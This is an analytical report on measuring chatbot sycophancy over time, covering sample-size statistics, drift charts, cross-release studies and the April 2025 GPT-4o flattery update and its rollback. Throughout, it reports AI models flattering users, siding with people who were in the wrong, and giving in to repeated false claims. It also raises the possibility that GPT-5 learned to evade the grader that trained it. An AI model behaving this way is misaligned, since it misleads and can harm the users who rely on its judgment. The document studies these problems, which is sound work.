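The figure 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. For a rise from 50% to 60%, the formula gives about 385 answers per wave. For a rise from 50% to 55%, it gives about 1,560, because halving the change roughly quadruples the required number. A reversal like the one Kirgis and colleagues found within two months would show up in a much smaller sample.

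These numbers are enough for a single comparison, but a weekly tracker makes about 52 a year. If each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the tracker will average 52 × 0.05 = 2.6 false alarms a year for a chatbot that never changes. Tracking three behaviors in five such chatbots would raise the average to 39.

The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each weekly test may raise a false alarm only about 0.1% of the time. This keeps the chance of any false alarm during the year at or below 5%. The 1.96 in the formula becomes about 3.30, and the number of answers needed to detect a five-point rise increases from 1,560 to about 3,400. Huang and Zhang used the slightly less strict Holm correction for their nine main tests. But it ranks all the results before deciding which are significant, so it doesn't suit a tracker that has to decide each week whether to raise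 an alarm.

### Repeated answers and paired prompts

Asking a chatbot about 39 posts 40 times each would give a much less precise score than asking about 1,560 different posts once each, because answers to the same post tend to be alike. Some posts get a sycophantic reply almost every time and others almost never, so the score would depend heavily on which 39 posts the tracker chose.

Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between questions. With m answers per question, the effective number of independent answers is

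total answers ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ].

Suppose the chatbot clears the writer 89% of the time on half of the posts and 11% of the time on the other half. Then ρ is about 0.6, and 1,560 answers to 39 posts give only as much information about posts in general as about 64 independent answers (1,560 ÷ 24.4). A tracker that treated all 1,560 as independent would report a margin of error about a fifth of the correct size.

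Using the same posts in every wave removes much of this problem, because the tracker compares answers to the same post and differences between posts cancel out. In the example, two runs of an unchanged chatbot would disagree on about 20% of posts. The tracker can ignore posts where the answer stayed the same and check whether more answers moved toward sycophancy than away from it.

With 625 posts, a five-point rise might mean that 78 answers became sycophantic and 47 stopped being sycophantic. If the chatbot had not changed, these two numbers would typically differ by only around 11 (the square root of the 125 changes). The difference of 31 is nearly three times as large, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The table shows how many answers a wave needs under each design, with one answer per question.

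| Rise to detect | Different questions, one test | Different questions, corrected for 52 tests | Same questions, one test | Same questions, corrected for 52 tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 points | 385 | 840 | 155 | 340 |
| 5 points | 1,560 | 3,400 | 625 | 1,370 |

The last two columns assume that answers to 20% of the questions change between waves. A tracker can measure the actual figure by running a fixed snapshot twice on the same day. Asking fewer questions matters most in the chat app. At the pace Wang and colleagues set for their software, a wave of 3,400 questions would take almost three days, while 1,370 would take a little over one.

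Repeating each question within a wave is still useful, because it averages out some of the randomness in individual answers. But it can't show whether a change extends to other questions, so extra money is usually better spent on new questions. A tracker that repeats questions should treat all the answers to a question as one unit when it calculates its margin of error. Huang and Zhang did this with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a random sample of questions, keeps all the answers to each one and recalculates the result.

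### Sudden changes and slow drift

Week-to-week tests can miss slow changes, as the hourly logprob alarm can. Suppose the chatbot's score rises by half a point each week, or 26 points in a year. With 625 fixed questions, chance alone typically moves the difference between two consecutive waves by about 1.8 points. The weekly test would raise an alarm about 6% of the time, compared with 5% if nothing had changed.

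Chauvin and colleagues suggest a cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which solves this. Each week the tracker adds the current score to the previous total, then subtracts a fixed baseline and a small allowance for chance. If the result is negative, the tracker resets the total to zero. It raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. In this example, a single wave's score typically varies by about 1.3 points, so the tracker might choose an allowance of 0.6 points and a limit of 6. The table shows the slow drift without random variation.

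| Week | Rise above baseline | Rise minus allowance | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 7.0 |

The alarm sounds in week 6, when the score has risen by only three points. In practice, random variation would make the alarm sound earlier or later. The last week with a total of zero is a rough estimate of when the drift began. A second chart with the signs reversed can detect a decline.

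With these settings and a perfectly known baseline, a chatbot that never changed would set off the alarm about once in eleven years. But the baseline is an estimate, and averaging ten early waves will typically leave it off by about 0.4 points. If it is 0.4 points too low, there would be a false alarm about every year and a half, so it's worth collecting more than ten waves before relying on the chart.

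A sudden jump of five points would bring the total to 4.4 in the first week and 8.8 in the second, so the chart would detect it a week late. The uncorrected weekly test has an 80% chance of detecting it immediately, so it is worth running both and repeating the test after a weekly alarm. The tracker should also keep a CUSUM chart for its anchor model, because a drifting judge can produce the same slow slope as a changing chatbot but would usually push up the anchor's chart as well. Leaked questions can also produce that slope, but they would probably affect only the commercial chatbot, so the tracker needs its reserve questions to detect a leak.

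## What repeated measurements of sycophancy have found

Whether chatbots have become more sycophantic depends on the behavior. Newer models are much less likely than older ones to abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it, but their praise follows the user's preferences more closely than earlier research found. They argue for whatever the user already wants to do about as much as they did in 2024. Nearly all of this evidence compares one release with another, so it reveals little about how a single product such as ChatGPT changed from month to month.

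### Fifty findings, tested again

The broadest evidence comes from Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*. Zou was also a coauthor of the 2023 study of ChatGPT. They took 50 widely cited findings about language models and repeated the original tests on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend line to show how the effect changed with the models' release dates, and read off its value for September 30, 2026. They then compared that value with the original result:

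relative effect size e = effect in September 2026 ÷ effect in the original paper

Suppose a 2023 paper found that models abandoned correct answers 40 percentage points more often when users challenged them. If the trend line is now at 6 points, e is 6 ÷ 40 = 0.15. Queen and Zou call a finding expired if e is 0.2 or less, so this one would have expired. If the line were at 60 points, e would be 1.5 and the effect would be stronger than in the original paper.

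| Verdict | Findings | Share | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expired | 22 | 44% | abandoning correct answers when challenged, inventing references, miscounting letters |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% | falling for jailbreaks, preferring longer answers when acting as a judge |
| Persists | 8 | 16% | mostly matters of preference and judgment |
| Strengthened | 3 | 6% | praise that follows the user's preference, judges that favor their own answers, uneven "random" numbers |

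Six of the eleven findings on sycophancy and deception had expired. That group mixes two subjects, and each finding counts for nine percentage points, so the fraction is a poor estimate of how far sycophancy has declined. According to the individual verdicts, models have largely stopped abandoning correct answers in the original tests, but their praise for a piece of work now depends even more on whether the user likes it.

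Some press accounts missed this distinction. One form of flattery had grown, but the finding closest to going along with the user, that models abandon a correct answer, had expired. Gubailovsky (2026), in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer make up references, but flatter more and more"), nevertheless told readers that the tendency to go along with the user had grown. Fewer than half of the findings had expired, and Gubailovsky gives their average life as about 16 months, but Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, wrote that most claims about language models fail within a few months.

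The effect-size rule is relative, so an effect that fell from 80 points to 16 counts as expired, while one that fell from 10 to 9 counts as persisting, even though the first is still larger. The verdict describes the trend across all the models, and Queen and Zou note that an expired effect can remain strong in some of them. "Strengthened" means stronger than in the original paper, so the effect could have grown before the first of the 20 models came out and stayed level since.

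### When the user keeps pushing

The good result on abandoned answers comes from the original tests, and such tests are usually short. When Tang and colleagues ran 25-turn conversations, every model gave in more often as the conversation went on, and GPT-5.6 Terra eventually accepted most of the false premises. Models gave in more to a simulated user who adapted to their replies than to a fixed script, and emotional appeals were the tactic most closely associated with giving in.

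A second study of persistent users seems to show much lower rates. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes tests of seven models in which the user kept repeating a false statement. Depending on the model, between 0.08% and 12.3% of responses affirmed the statement. Some models went back and forth between accepting and rejecting the same statement.

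These percentages count responses, while Tang and colleagues counted conversations, so low rates per response and high rates per conversation can both be right. If a model had a 5% chance of giving in on each turn, independently of the others, it would give in at least once in 72% of 25-turn conversations (1 − 0.95²⁵). Real turns aren't independent, though, and repeating a claim is a weaker tactic than adapting to the model's replies.

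### One-sided advice from 54 models

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) looked for a trend in how one-sidedly models support a user's plans. For an experiment on how chatbots affect people's choices, they wrote 60 opening messages, two for each of 30 decisions. In one decision, the user has $3 and can send some of it to a stranger. The user leans toward sending a substantial amount in one message and toward sending little or nothing in the other.

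They sent the messages through APIs to 54 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Mistral, Alibaba and xAI, besides the two models in their experiment. Claude Sonnet 4 then counted the arguments for and against the user's leaning in each first reply. The score is the average share of arguments that support the user. The two messages in each pair lean opposite ways, so a model that always argued for generosity would score 50% on the money question, the same as a perfectly balanced one.

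All 54 models gave more supporting than opposing arguments, and on average each agreed with and flattered the user. The earliest models were moderately less sycophantic than later ones. Since 2024 the trend has been slightly upward but not statistically significant (p = 0.136). Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant trend in flattery or agreement either.

Conlon and Schwardmann also instructed a version of their own chatbot to be more sycophantic, and they calculate that ordinary models would take 10.1 years to reach its level at the fitted rate. The trend's p-value of 0.136 implies a 95% confidence interval from a slight decline to a rise about 2.3 times as fast as the fitted one. At that upper limit, models would reach that level in a little over four years. The study is therefore good evidence against a rapid rise in this kind of sycophancy, but a slow one remains possible.

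Two features of the test may hide part of any trend. About 24% of the replies contained no argument that the judge could count for either side, and Conlon and Schwardmann scored these at 50%, which is reasonable but pulls all the models' scores closer together. They also gave every model the same system prompt, which asked for a friendly conversation and replies of about two sentences. This makes the models easier to compare, but it leaves out any instructions that providers add in their apps, and such short replies leave little room for praise. Conlon and Schwardmann also collected replies from the ChatGPT app, but only as a single point on their chart. Wang and colleagues found most systems more sycophantic in the app than through the API, so users may experience more sycophancy than the test shows, and it may have changed differently over time.

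### OpenAI's figures for GPT-5

OpenAI reported a large improvement when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's system card compares the new models with the most recent version of GPT-4o, on a scale where lower scores are better:

| Measurement | GPT-4o | GPT-5, fast model | GPT-5, reasoning model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed set of messages likely to draw a bad response | 0.145 | 0.052 | 0.040 |
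| Real traffic, free users | baseline | 69% less sycophancy | not reported |
| Real traffic, paid users | baseline | 75% less sycophancy | not reported |

The real-traffic figures come from early A/B tests, in which OpenAI graded a random sample of responses. Outsiders can't run these tests. They cover the questions people actually ask in the app. Because different users get the two models during the same period, a change in what people talk about can't explain the difference between the models' results.

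OpenAI called the measurement preliminary and published only the percentage reductions. For free users, the share of sycophantic responses could have fallen from 10% with GPT-4o to about 3% with GPT-5, or from 1% to 0.3%. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5, and it doesn't say in the card whether the same grader produced the test results. If it did, the model may have learned to avoid the sycophancy that grader detects while keeping subtler habits.

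Outside tests agree that GPT-5 is less sycophantic than GPT-4o, but the size of the drop is uncertain. In the Princeton audit by Kirgis and colleagues, GPT-5's sycophancy score in the app was about half of GPT-4o's. Ye and colleagues point out that GPT-5 remained substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT, a test of personal advice.

Both claims can be true, because OpenAI reported how much sycophancy fell, while ELEPHANT measures how much a model shows. But they also suggest that the improvement was uneven. If a model had started at the first ELEPHANT study's average of 76% for emotional validation and cut that behavior by 69%, it would be at about 24%, too close to the human rate of 22% to be called substantially sycophantic on that measure. OpenAI's grader was probably counting something else, such as open flattery.

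### Reconciling the results by kind

The studies conflict much less once each result is matched to the behavior it concerns.

| Behavior | Evidence | Direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abandoning a correct answer after a short challenge | Queen and Zou, 20 models | sharply down |
| Accepting a false claim under long pressure | Tang and colleagues, up to 25 turns | still common, trend unknown |
| Praise that follows the user's preference | Queen and Zou, 20 models | up from the original finding |
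| One-sided arguments for the user's plan | Conlon and Schwardmann, 54 models | roughly level since 2024 |
| Sycophancy in ordinary ChatGPT use | OpenAI, GPT-4o and GPT-5 | down by 69% to 75% |
| Validation and accepted premises in personal advice | ELEPHANT, as reported by Ye and colleagues | still high in GPT-5, trend unknown |

There is some reason to expect these behaviors to change separately. Ye and colleagues cite Vennemeyer and colleagues (2025), who found that a model represents agreement and praise separately, and that researchers can strengthen or weaken one without changing the other. A provider could therefore train away one behavior but not the other.

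False agreement is also easier to train against than excessive praise, because factual questions have right answers to check against and there is no such standard for how much praise a poem deserves. Queen and Zou describe the expired findings as mostly failures of capability, and they include abandoned answers among them. But better knowledge can't be the whole explanation. When Tang and colleagues examined models whose reasoning they could read, they often found the correct position still in the reasoning while the reply conceded the point. A decline in this behavior therefore probably also required training models to disagree with users.

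Sycophancy rates also vary with the subject of the conversation. In figures Willison quoted in May 2026, Anthropic reported sycophantic behavior in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. A shift in what people discuss can therefore look like a change in the model. For example, if relationships made up 10% of such conversations and the rate for everything else were 7%, the overall rate would be 8.8%. If relationships grew to 20% of conversations, the overall rate would rise to 10.6% without any update to the model.

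*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* provides a second set of measurements for personal advice, covering 2026 models. It tested ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash with an adapted version of ELEPHANT. It kept the earlier grading instructions and used a dated GPT-4o snapshot as the judge, which makes comparison with older results more credible. Its test of moral judgment needed no LLM judge because it directly compared the verdicts on the two sides of a conflict. But the study compared the app with the API, and one more round of measurements is too little to establish a trend.

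### What happens between releases

Queen and Zou, like Conlon and Schwardmann, compared releases by giving models of different ages the same test, with the same grading, within a short period. This avoids most of the problems of a long series, since the judge and the questions have no time to change. But each model appears only once, in whatever form the provider is serving at the time. If an alias has moved to a newer snapshot since its launch, the result is also plotted under the wrong date.

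Tracking one product means repeatedly testing the same app under the same name. ChatGPT's history in 2025 shows how much comparing releases can miss.

| Date in 2025 | Model name | Change in ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 24–25 | GPT-4o | an update makes the model flatter users |
| April 28 | GPT-4o | OpenAI begins to withdraw the update |
| August 7 | GPT-5 | launch of a model that OpenAI measured as far less sycophantic |
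| later in August | GPT-5 | a warmer personality |
| October 3 | GPT-5 | an update for people in distress |

A study with one result for GPT-4o and one for GPT-5 would show a single improvement. It would miss the rise and fall in sycophancy in April, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. It would also miss the reversal between August and October that Kirgis and colleagues found under an unchanged name. Nobody outside OpenAI can now test the April version, because the company withdrew it.

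Only the provider measured the August change. OpenAI announced that it was making GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" after users complained that it was too formal. It promised small touches such as "Good question", which it distinguished from flattery, and said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* objected that OpenAI had not explained how praising a user's question differs from sycophancy. The announcement gave no figures, and the system card's reductions of 69% and 75% predate the change.

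OpenAI may have been right, but there was reason to check. Ye and colleagues cite a study by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), which found that training models to be warm and empathetic made them substantially more sycophantic. On OpenAI's developer forum, *Mob Rule and Sycophancy* complained that "Great question!" had begun to appear in responses and asked whether the change affected only the app. A tracker that counted praise separately from agreement could have measured the effect within a day or two.

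Users do some of this tracking informally. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who compare ChatGPT's answers across versions, put the same prompt to Claude or Gemini, or pretend to be somebody else to see whether the verdict changes. The last method is a rough version of ELEPHANT's matched pairs. One user reported that versions released after May had become overly agreeable, but without fixed questions and saved answers, nobody can tell whether such a report reflects an update, a different topic or chance.

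A product can also become more sycophantic while its model stays the same, because Jain and colleagues found that memory of earlier conversations can make answers more agreeable. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) notes that leading models can now take in more than a million tokens, enough for long conversation histories. If apps give their models more of this history each year, regular users may see an increase in sycophancy that a test with standard opening messages would not detect.

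### Near-daily surveys on another subject

Researchers have already tracked models closely over time on other subjects. In the largest example, *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season*, Cen and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models a structured survey of more than 12,000 questions almost every day from July through November 2024. They varied the questions' content and format to separate changes over time from sensitivity to wording. They also analyzed how answers shifted when the prompt contained demographic information, which is close to testing whether a model tells different people what they want to hear.

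The survey ended five months before the GPT-4o episode, in which the flattering update was in wide use for about four days. A tracker that tested ChatGPT on one random day a month would have had about a 13% chance of testing that update (4 ÷ 30), and a weekly tracker about a 57% chance (4 ÷ 7). A daily tracker would have tested it several times. For a shift that lasts weeks, such as the one between August and October 2025, weekly testing would be enough.

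Cen and colleagues also published their dataset, so others can search it for changes that the original analyses did not cover. A sycophancy tracker could copy most of this design but use fewer questions and run them regularly in the chat app. The studies of 2026 models described above provide the questions and grading methods, but none of them involved testing the same app on a regular schedule.

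## Judging whether a change serves engagement and has been left uncorrected

If a tracker tested the app every week and found ChatGPT siding with users more often than before, the rising score would be evidence that ChatGPT had started flattering people more. It would not show that OpenAI was doing this to keep them coming back, though many readers would conclude that.

1. The change is real. Repeated waves, several accounts and an anchor model can establish this from outside.
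2. It runs in the direction that engagement rewards. This takes separate evidence that people rate a chatbot more highly, or use it more, when it behaves this way.
3. The provider knew. A public admission is enough, and so is a report that the provider acknowledged receiving. Angry posts on social media are weaker evidence, because a company may have missed them or had reason to doubt them.
4. The provider did not correct it. Only later waves can show this.

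A company could meet all four conditions without having put engagement ahead of its users. It might leave a flaw alone because fixing it would make the model worse at something else. Establishing motive therefore requires further evidence, from records that outsiders rarely see.

The public record on GPT-4o is unusually full. It shows a burst of flattery that lasted about four days in April 2025 and a milder agreeableness that lasted much longer, and the two cases call for different verdicts.

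### How the April update got through

The most detailed account of how OpenAI made its April update is *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI's engineers built many candidates for the update, each with a slightly different training recipe. The company kept the few that scored best on intelligence and safety and A/B tested them on some of its users. Users preferred the answers of the winning version, which staff called HH, and four employees told the reporters that users were also more likely to come back to it daily.

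HH combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI wrote on May 2 that each change had looked beneficial by itself. In what it called an early assessment, the company said it believed the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, but none of the launch tests tracked sycophancy. Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. The remaining safeguard was a hands-on trial by staff, and the two accounts of it differ. OpenAI says some testers felt the model was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in that trial, and some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone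 found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees said the team opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

Both accounts could be literally true if the discussion took place outside the formal trial. But they differ on the third question, whether the provider knew. According to OpenAI, the company overlooked a vague warning, while according to the employees, some staff had correctly identified the problem before launch. Either way, OpenAI released HH because users in the A/B test liked it, and later called that the wrong decision.

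### What a tracker could have seen

The table sets the events beside what a daily test of the chat app might have shown.

| Date in 2025 | Event | Likely result of a daily test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late March | OpenAI releases GG, the version before HH | a first rise in sycophancy |
| Before April 24 | A/B test of HH on a small share of users | nothing, unless a test account is in the experiment |
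| April 24–25 | HH reaches all users | a jump, on some accounts a day before others |
| Late on April 27 | OpenAI changes the system prompt to reduce the flattery | a partial fall the next day |
| April 28–29 | rollback to GG over about 24 hours | a return to the level of early April |

A tracker would have had little advantage in speed, because users complained at once and OpenAI had decided by Sunday, two days after the rollout ended, to withdraw HH. But a tracker could have measured how much the behavior had changed and how much of that change the emergency prompt reversed, neither of which OpenAI has published.

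As the last row of the table shows, a tracker that took its baseline in early April would have seen the score return to that baseline on April 29 and wrongly reported a full correction. To notice that the chatbot was already too agreeable in early April, the tracker would have needed results from before late March or a fixed standard, such as human answers to the same questions.

OpenAI also made promises in its two posts that outsiders can check. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, published on April 29, the company said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily and steer the model away from sycophancy through training and system prompts. On May 2, it said bad behavior could now block a launch even if A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch checks, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

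Most of these promises concern procedures inside the company. The sycophancy scores in GPT-5's system card suggest that OpenAI did build the tests. Its record on announcements is worse, since it gave late notice of the shorter thinking times in January 2026.

### The agreeableness that remained

OpenAI described the restored version, GG, as more balanced. It was more balanced than HH, but Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

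The habit was older than GG. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, based two experiments on four Reddit posts about conflicts in which GPT-4o had sided with a writer whom other users blamed. According to the preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the model was a snapshot from November 2024. The researchers chose the posts because the model had sided with the writer, so the posts show that the habit existed but not how common it was.

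GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default model until GPT-5 replaced it on August 7, 101 days after the rollback began. On OpenAI's own test, the latest GPT-4o still scored almost three times as high for sycophancy as the fast GPT-5 model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. These cases are why a delay of months matters, though they can't be used to estimate how often the model was sycophantic.

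OpenAI's correction in August was only partial, because users protested so strongly that the company soon gave paying subscribers access to GPT-4o again. In October it began sending sensitive conversations to GPT-5, and at the end of that month Altman said in a livestream that GPT-4o was harming some users but would stay available to paying adults for now. According to a Wall Street Journal article that To Vima republished in February 2026, questions about the model overwhelmed all others at that event.

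On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that newer models offered the warmth and creative help that people had valued, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates demand, because only subscribers could use the model and they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that OpenAI was also removing the model because it had found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain. The announcement does not mention this reason.

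The few people still using GPT-4o resisted its retirement intensely. More than 20,000 people signed petitions, one of which demanded Altman's retirement instead of the model's. According to The Decoder, a Syracuse University researcher found clear emotional attachment in about 27% of the #Keep4o posts analyzed. Some users built their own replacements, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. The original remained available through the API, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

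### Whether agreement brings people back

GPT-4o's fans are a small, self-selected group, so their loyalty is only weak evidence that agreeableness is good for business. Experiments are a better guide to what most people want, but the results of the main ones seem at first to conflict.

In the most realistic experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those given a sycophantic version rated their likelihood of using the chatbot again 13% higher than those given a version that disapproved of what they had done. They also rated its answers 9% higher and trusted it more, but they were more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

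Conlon and Schwardmann found a slight preference in the other direction. Their 1,510 participants made decisions about investments, taxes, sharing money and similar matters, and talked some of them over with a chatbot for up to four minutes. In some chats, the system prompt told the chatbot to help people feel confident in the way they were leaning, which raised the share of its arguments supporting the user from 62% to 77%. People rated this version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on a five-point scale. They were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though this difference was only marginally significant.

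The conflict is partly due to differences in the tasks, and the doses differ even more than the tasks do. Someone describing a quarrel with a friend may be hoping for support, while someone estimating a tax bill mainly wants the right number.

| Study | Less agreeable version | More agreeable version | Which one people preferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheng and colleagues | calls the user's actions unjustified | calls them justified, about as often as commercial chatbots do | more agreeable |
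| Conlon and Schwardmann | about as sycophantic as current models | more sycophantic than all 54 other models tested | less agreeable, by a little |

The two results are compatible because commercial chatbots resemble the *more* agreeable version in the first study and the *less* agreeable version in the second. People may prefer the current level of agreeableness to open disapproval and, slightly, to extra support. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have set their models close to the level users like best.

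Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, so their participants may just have disliked a chatbot that condemned them. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included one in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They had 500 people chat briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, unlabeled and in random order, and then choose one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6%, compared with 33.3% in an even split. Those who picked it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who picked the challenging one more often said it gave the most objective advice.

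*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes trials in which researchers adjusted how strongly a chatbot tried to bond with people. Engagement and attachment peaked at a moderate setting and fell at the highest one. The chatbot's appeal also faded with repeated exposure, compared with that of a chatbot that avoided bonding. These results are a reason not to assume that every increase in flattery raises use, although bonding isn't the same as sycophancy.

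Nearly all of this evidence concerns what people say after a short chat, but Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood by it over time. They ended up less satisfied with their real social interactions than people who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), a downside that thumbs-up clicks would not record. But the study assigned participants a conversation every other day, so it could not measure whether they would have come back by choice.

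HH's A/B test is the most relevant evidence available because it measured actual return visits, although it became public through unnamed employees and without figures. It also compared whole updates, so better memory or fresher information could have brought people back as easily as flattery. In the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, people who did not know which model they had were 5.6 points more likely to want GPT-5.2 again than GPT-4o. That difference is nearly four times the effect of added sycophancy, so a better model can easily hide flattery's effect on return visits.

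A tracker can most easily support the claim that engagement caused a change when a chatbot moves from neutral toward affirming in conversations about personal problems. The evidence is much weaker when an already agreeable model starts giving more one-sided financial advice.

### Innocent explanations

A provider may have accepted some sycophancy to make its chatbot warmer. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that training for warmth made models more sycophantic, which supports this explanation. But a friendly reply can still tell people that they were wrong. When Cheng and colleagues rewrote the same verdicts in a friendlier or a more machine-like style, the style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to apologize. A tracker can test the explanation by scoring warmth and agreement separately. If a rival chatbot is just as warm but tells far fewer people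 who behaved badly that they were in the right, the trade-off is at least avoidable.

The provider may also be giving users what they ask for. OpenAI says it restored GPT-4o because some subscribers wanted more time to switch and preferred its style. Adults can reasonably choose a gentle chatbot, but they don't choose an unannounced default, so trackers should test the default settings first. Users who ask for warmth aren't asking for bad advice, and they haven't really chosen a chatbot that takes their side if they don't notice it doing so. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often called the sycophantic chatbot objective or fair.

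Sycophancy can also be a side effect of improving something else, as OpenAI's account of the April update suggests. This would explain how a problem began, but not why it continued after the company knew about it. It also doesn't rule out drift driven by engagement, since OpenAI thinks user ratings probably contributed to the flattery.

Finally, the problem may be hard to fix. Fortune (2025) reported after the rollback that, according to experts, small interventions bring small improvements and a full solution would require deeper changes to training. A provider working on such changes may look idle from outside for months.

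### A test for "uncorrected"

Because a slow repair and a refusal to repair look the same at first, trackers need a rule that they set in advance. A fair one has four parts:

1. A dated public report names the product, the behavior and the score, and the tracker sends it to the provider.
2. The measure is repeatable, with fixed questions, a fixed judge and stored answers.
3. The report states an interval and how large an improvement would count as a correction.
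4. A later wave, after the interval has passed, shows no such improvement.

The first part also covers knowledge, because a provider that has acknowledged the report can't claim it was unaware. An interval of 90 days seems reasonable. OpenAI's emergency prompt came within three days of HH's full release, and the update for people in distress came 57 days after GPT-5's launch, so 90 days leaves time for new training as well as quick repairs.

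The fourth part is easy to get wrong, because a small test may fail to detect an improvement that did happen. Say a chatbot sides with 60% of Reddit posters who were in the wrong, and the report asks for a fall of ten points. After 90 days the score is 58%. When the tracker asks the same questions in both waves, the margin of error for the difference is about

1.96 × √(share of answers that changed ÷ number of questions).

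If 20% of the answers changed, the results would be:

| Number of questions | Measured fall | Margin of error | Plausible range | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 625 | 2 points | ±3.5 | from a rise of 1.5 to a fall of 5.5 | uncorrected |
| 100 | 2 points | ±8.8 | from a rise of 6.8 to a fall of 10.8 | undecided |

Only the larger test rules out a ten-point improvement. If the score had fallen by six points in that test, the fair description would be "partly corrected".

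By this rule, OpenAI corrected the April spike long before any deadline. The agreeableness that remained is harder to classify. Altman's post could count as the public report, and the default model changed 101 days later. But none of the series described so far covers the app from May to July, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the company had reduced the problem before then. Tracking that began in May 2025 could have shown this by August. From then on, it would have had to report the default and optional models separately, because GPT-5 corrected the default but left the optional model in place.

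A company's growth targets can also give a tracker good reason to keep testing after a correction has improved the score. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange", told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Such targets are ordinary, and this one doesn't show that OpenAI made its model more flattering to meet it.

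### The records that would settle motive

Even a clear finding that a change was left uncorrected does not explain why the company left it. The evidence that could explain this is inside the company, and for GPT-4o only fragments of it are public.

| Internal record | What it could show | What is public about GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Launch criteria | whether a bad sycophancy result could have stopped a release | no launch test for sycophancy in April 2025 |
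| A/B results for each candidate | how much return visits rose, and in which conversations | employees' reports of a rise, without figures |
| Reward signals and their weights | how strongly training favored answers that users liked | the added thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, without its weight |
| Testers' notes and messages | who raised sycophancy, and when | two differing accounts |
| Reasons for choosing the rollback version | whether usage figures counted in favor of GG | a reported wish to keep its technical gains |

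Retention results can be misleading evidence that a change serves engagement, because a more useful chatbot would also bring people back. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the Times that the company watches whether people return because it shows that ChatGPT is useful. The results become informative when they separate usefulness from other causes. For example, a company might have tested the same update with and without the signal from user ratings. If return visits rose only with the signal, and sycophancy rose with them, usefulness would be a poor explanation for the increase in visits.

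Records of the options a company rejected would reveal even more. If OpenAI had a version of GG with the same technical skills but less flattery, and dropped it because fewer people came back, that would be strong evidence that it kept GG for engagement. If no such version existed, keeping GG looks more like the trade-off that employees described. Some of these records may surface in the 13 lawsuits against OpenAI that a California judge ruled to consolidate in early 2026, according to To Vima.

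## What providers disclose about versions and what trackers need

Trackers usually don't know which version of a model gave a particular answer, although the provider could publish that information the same day. A company's reasons for keeping a flattering model are harder to learn, and lawsuits may take years to reveal them.

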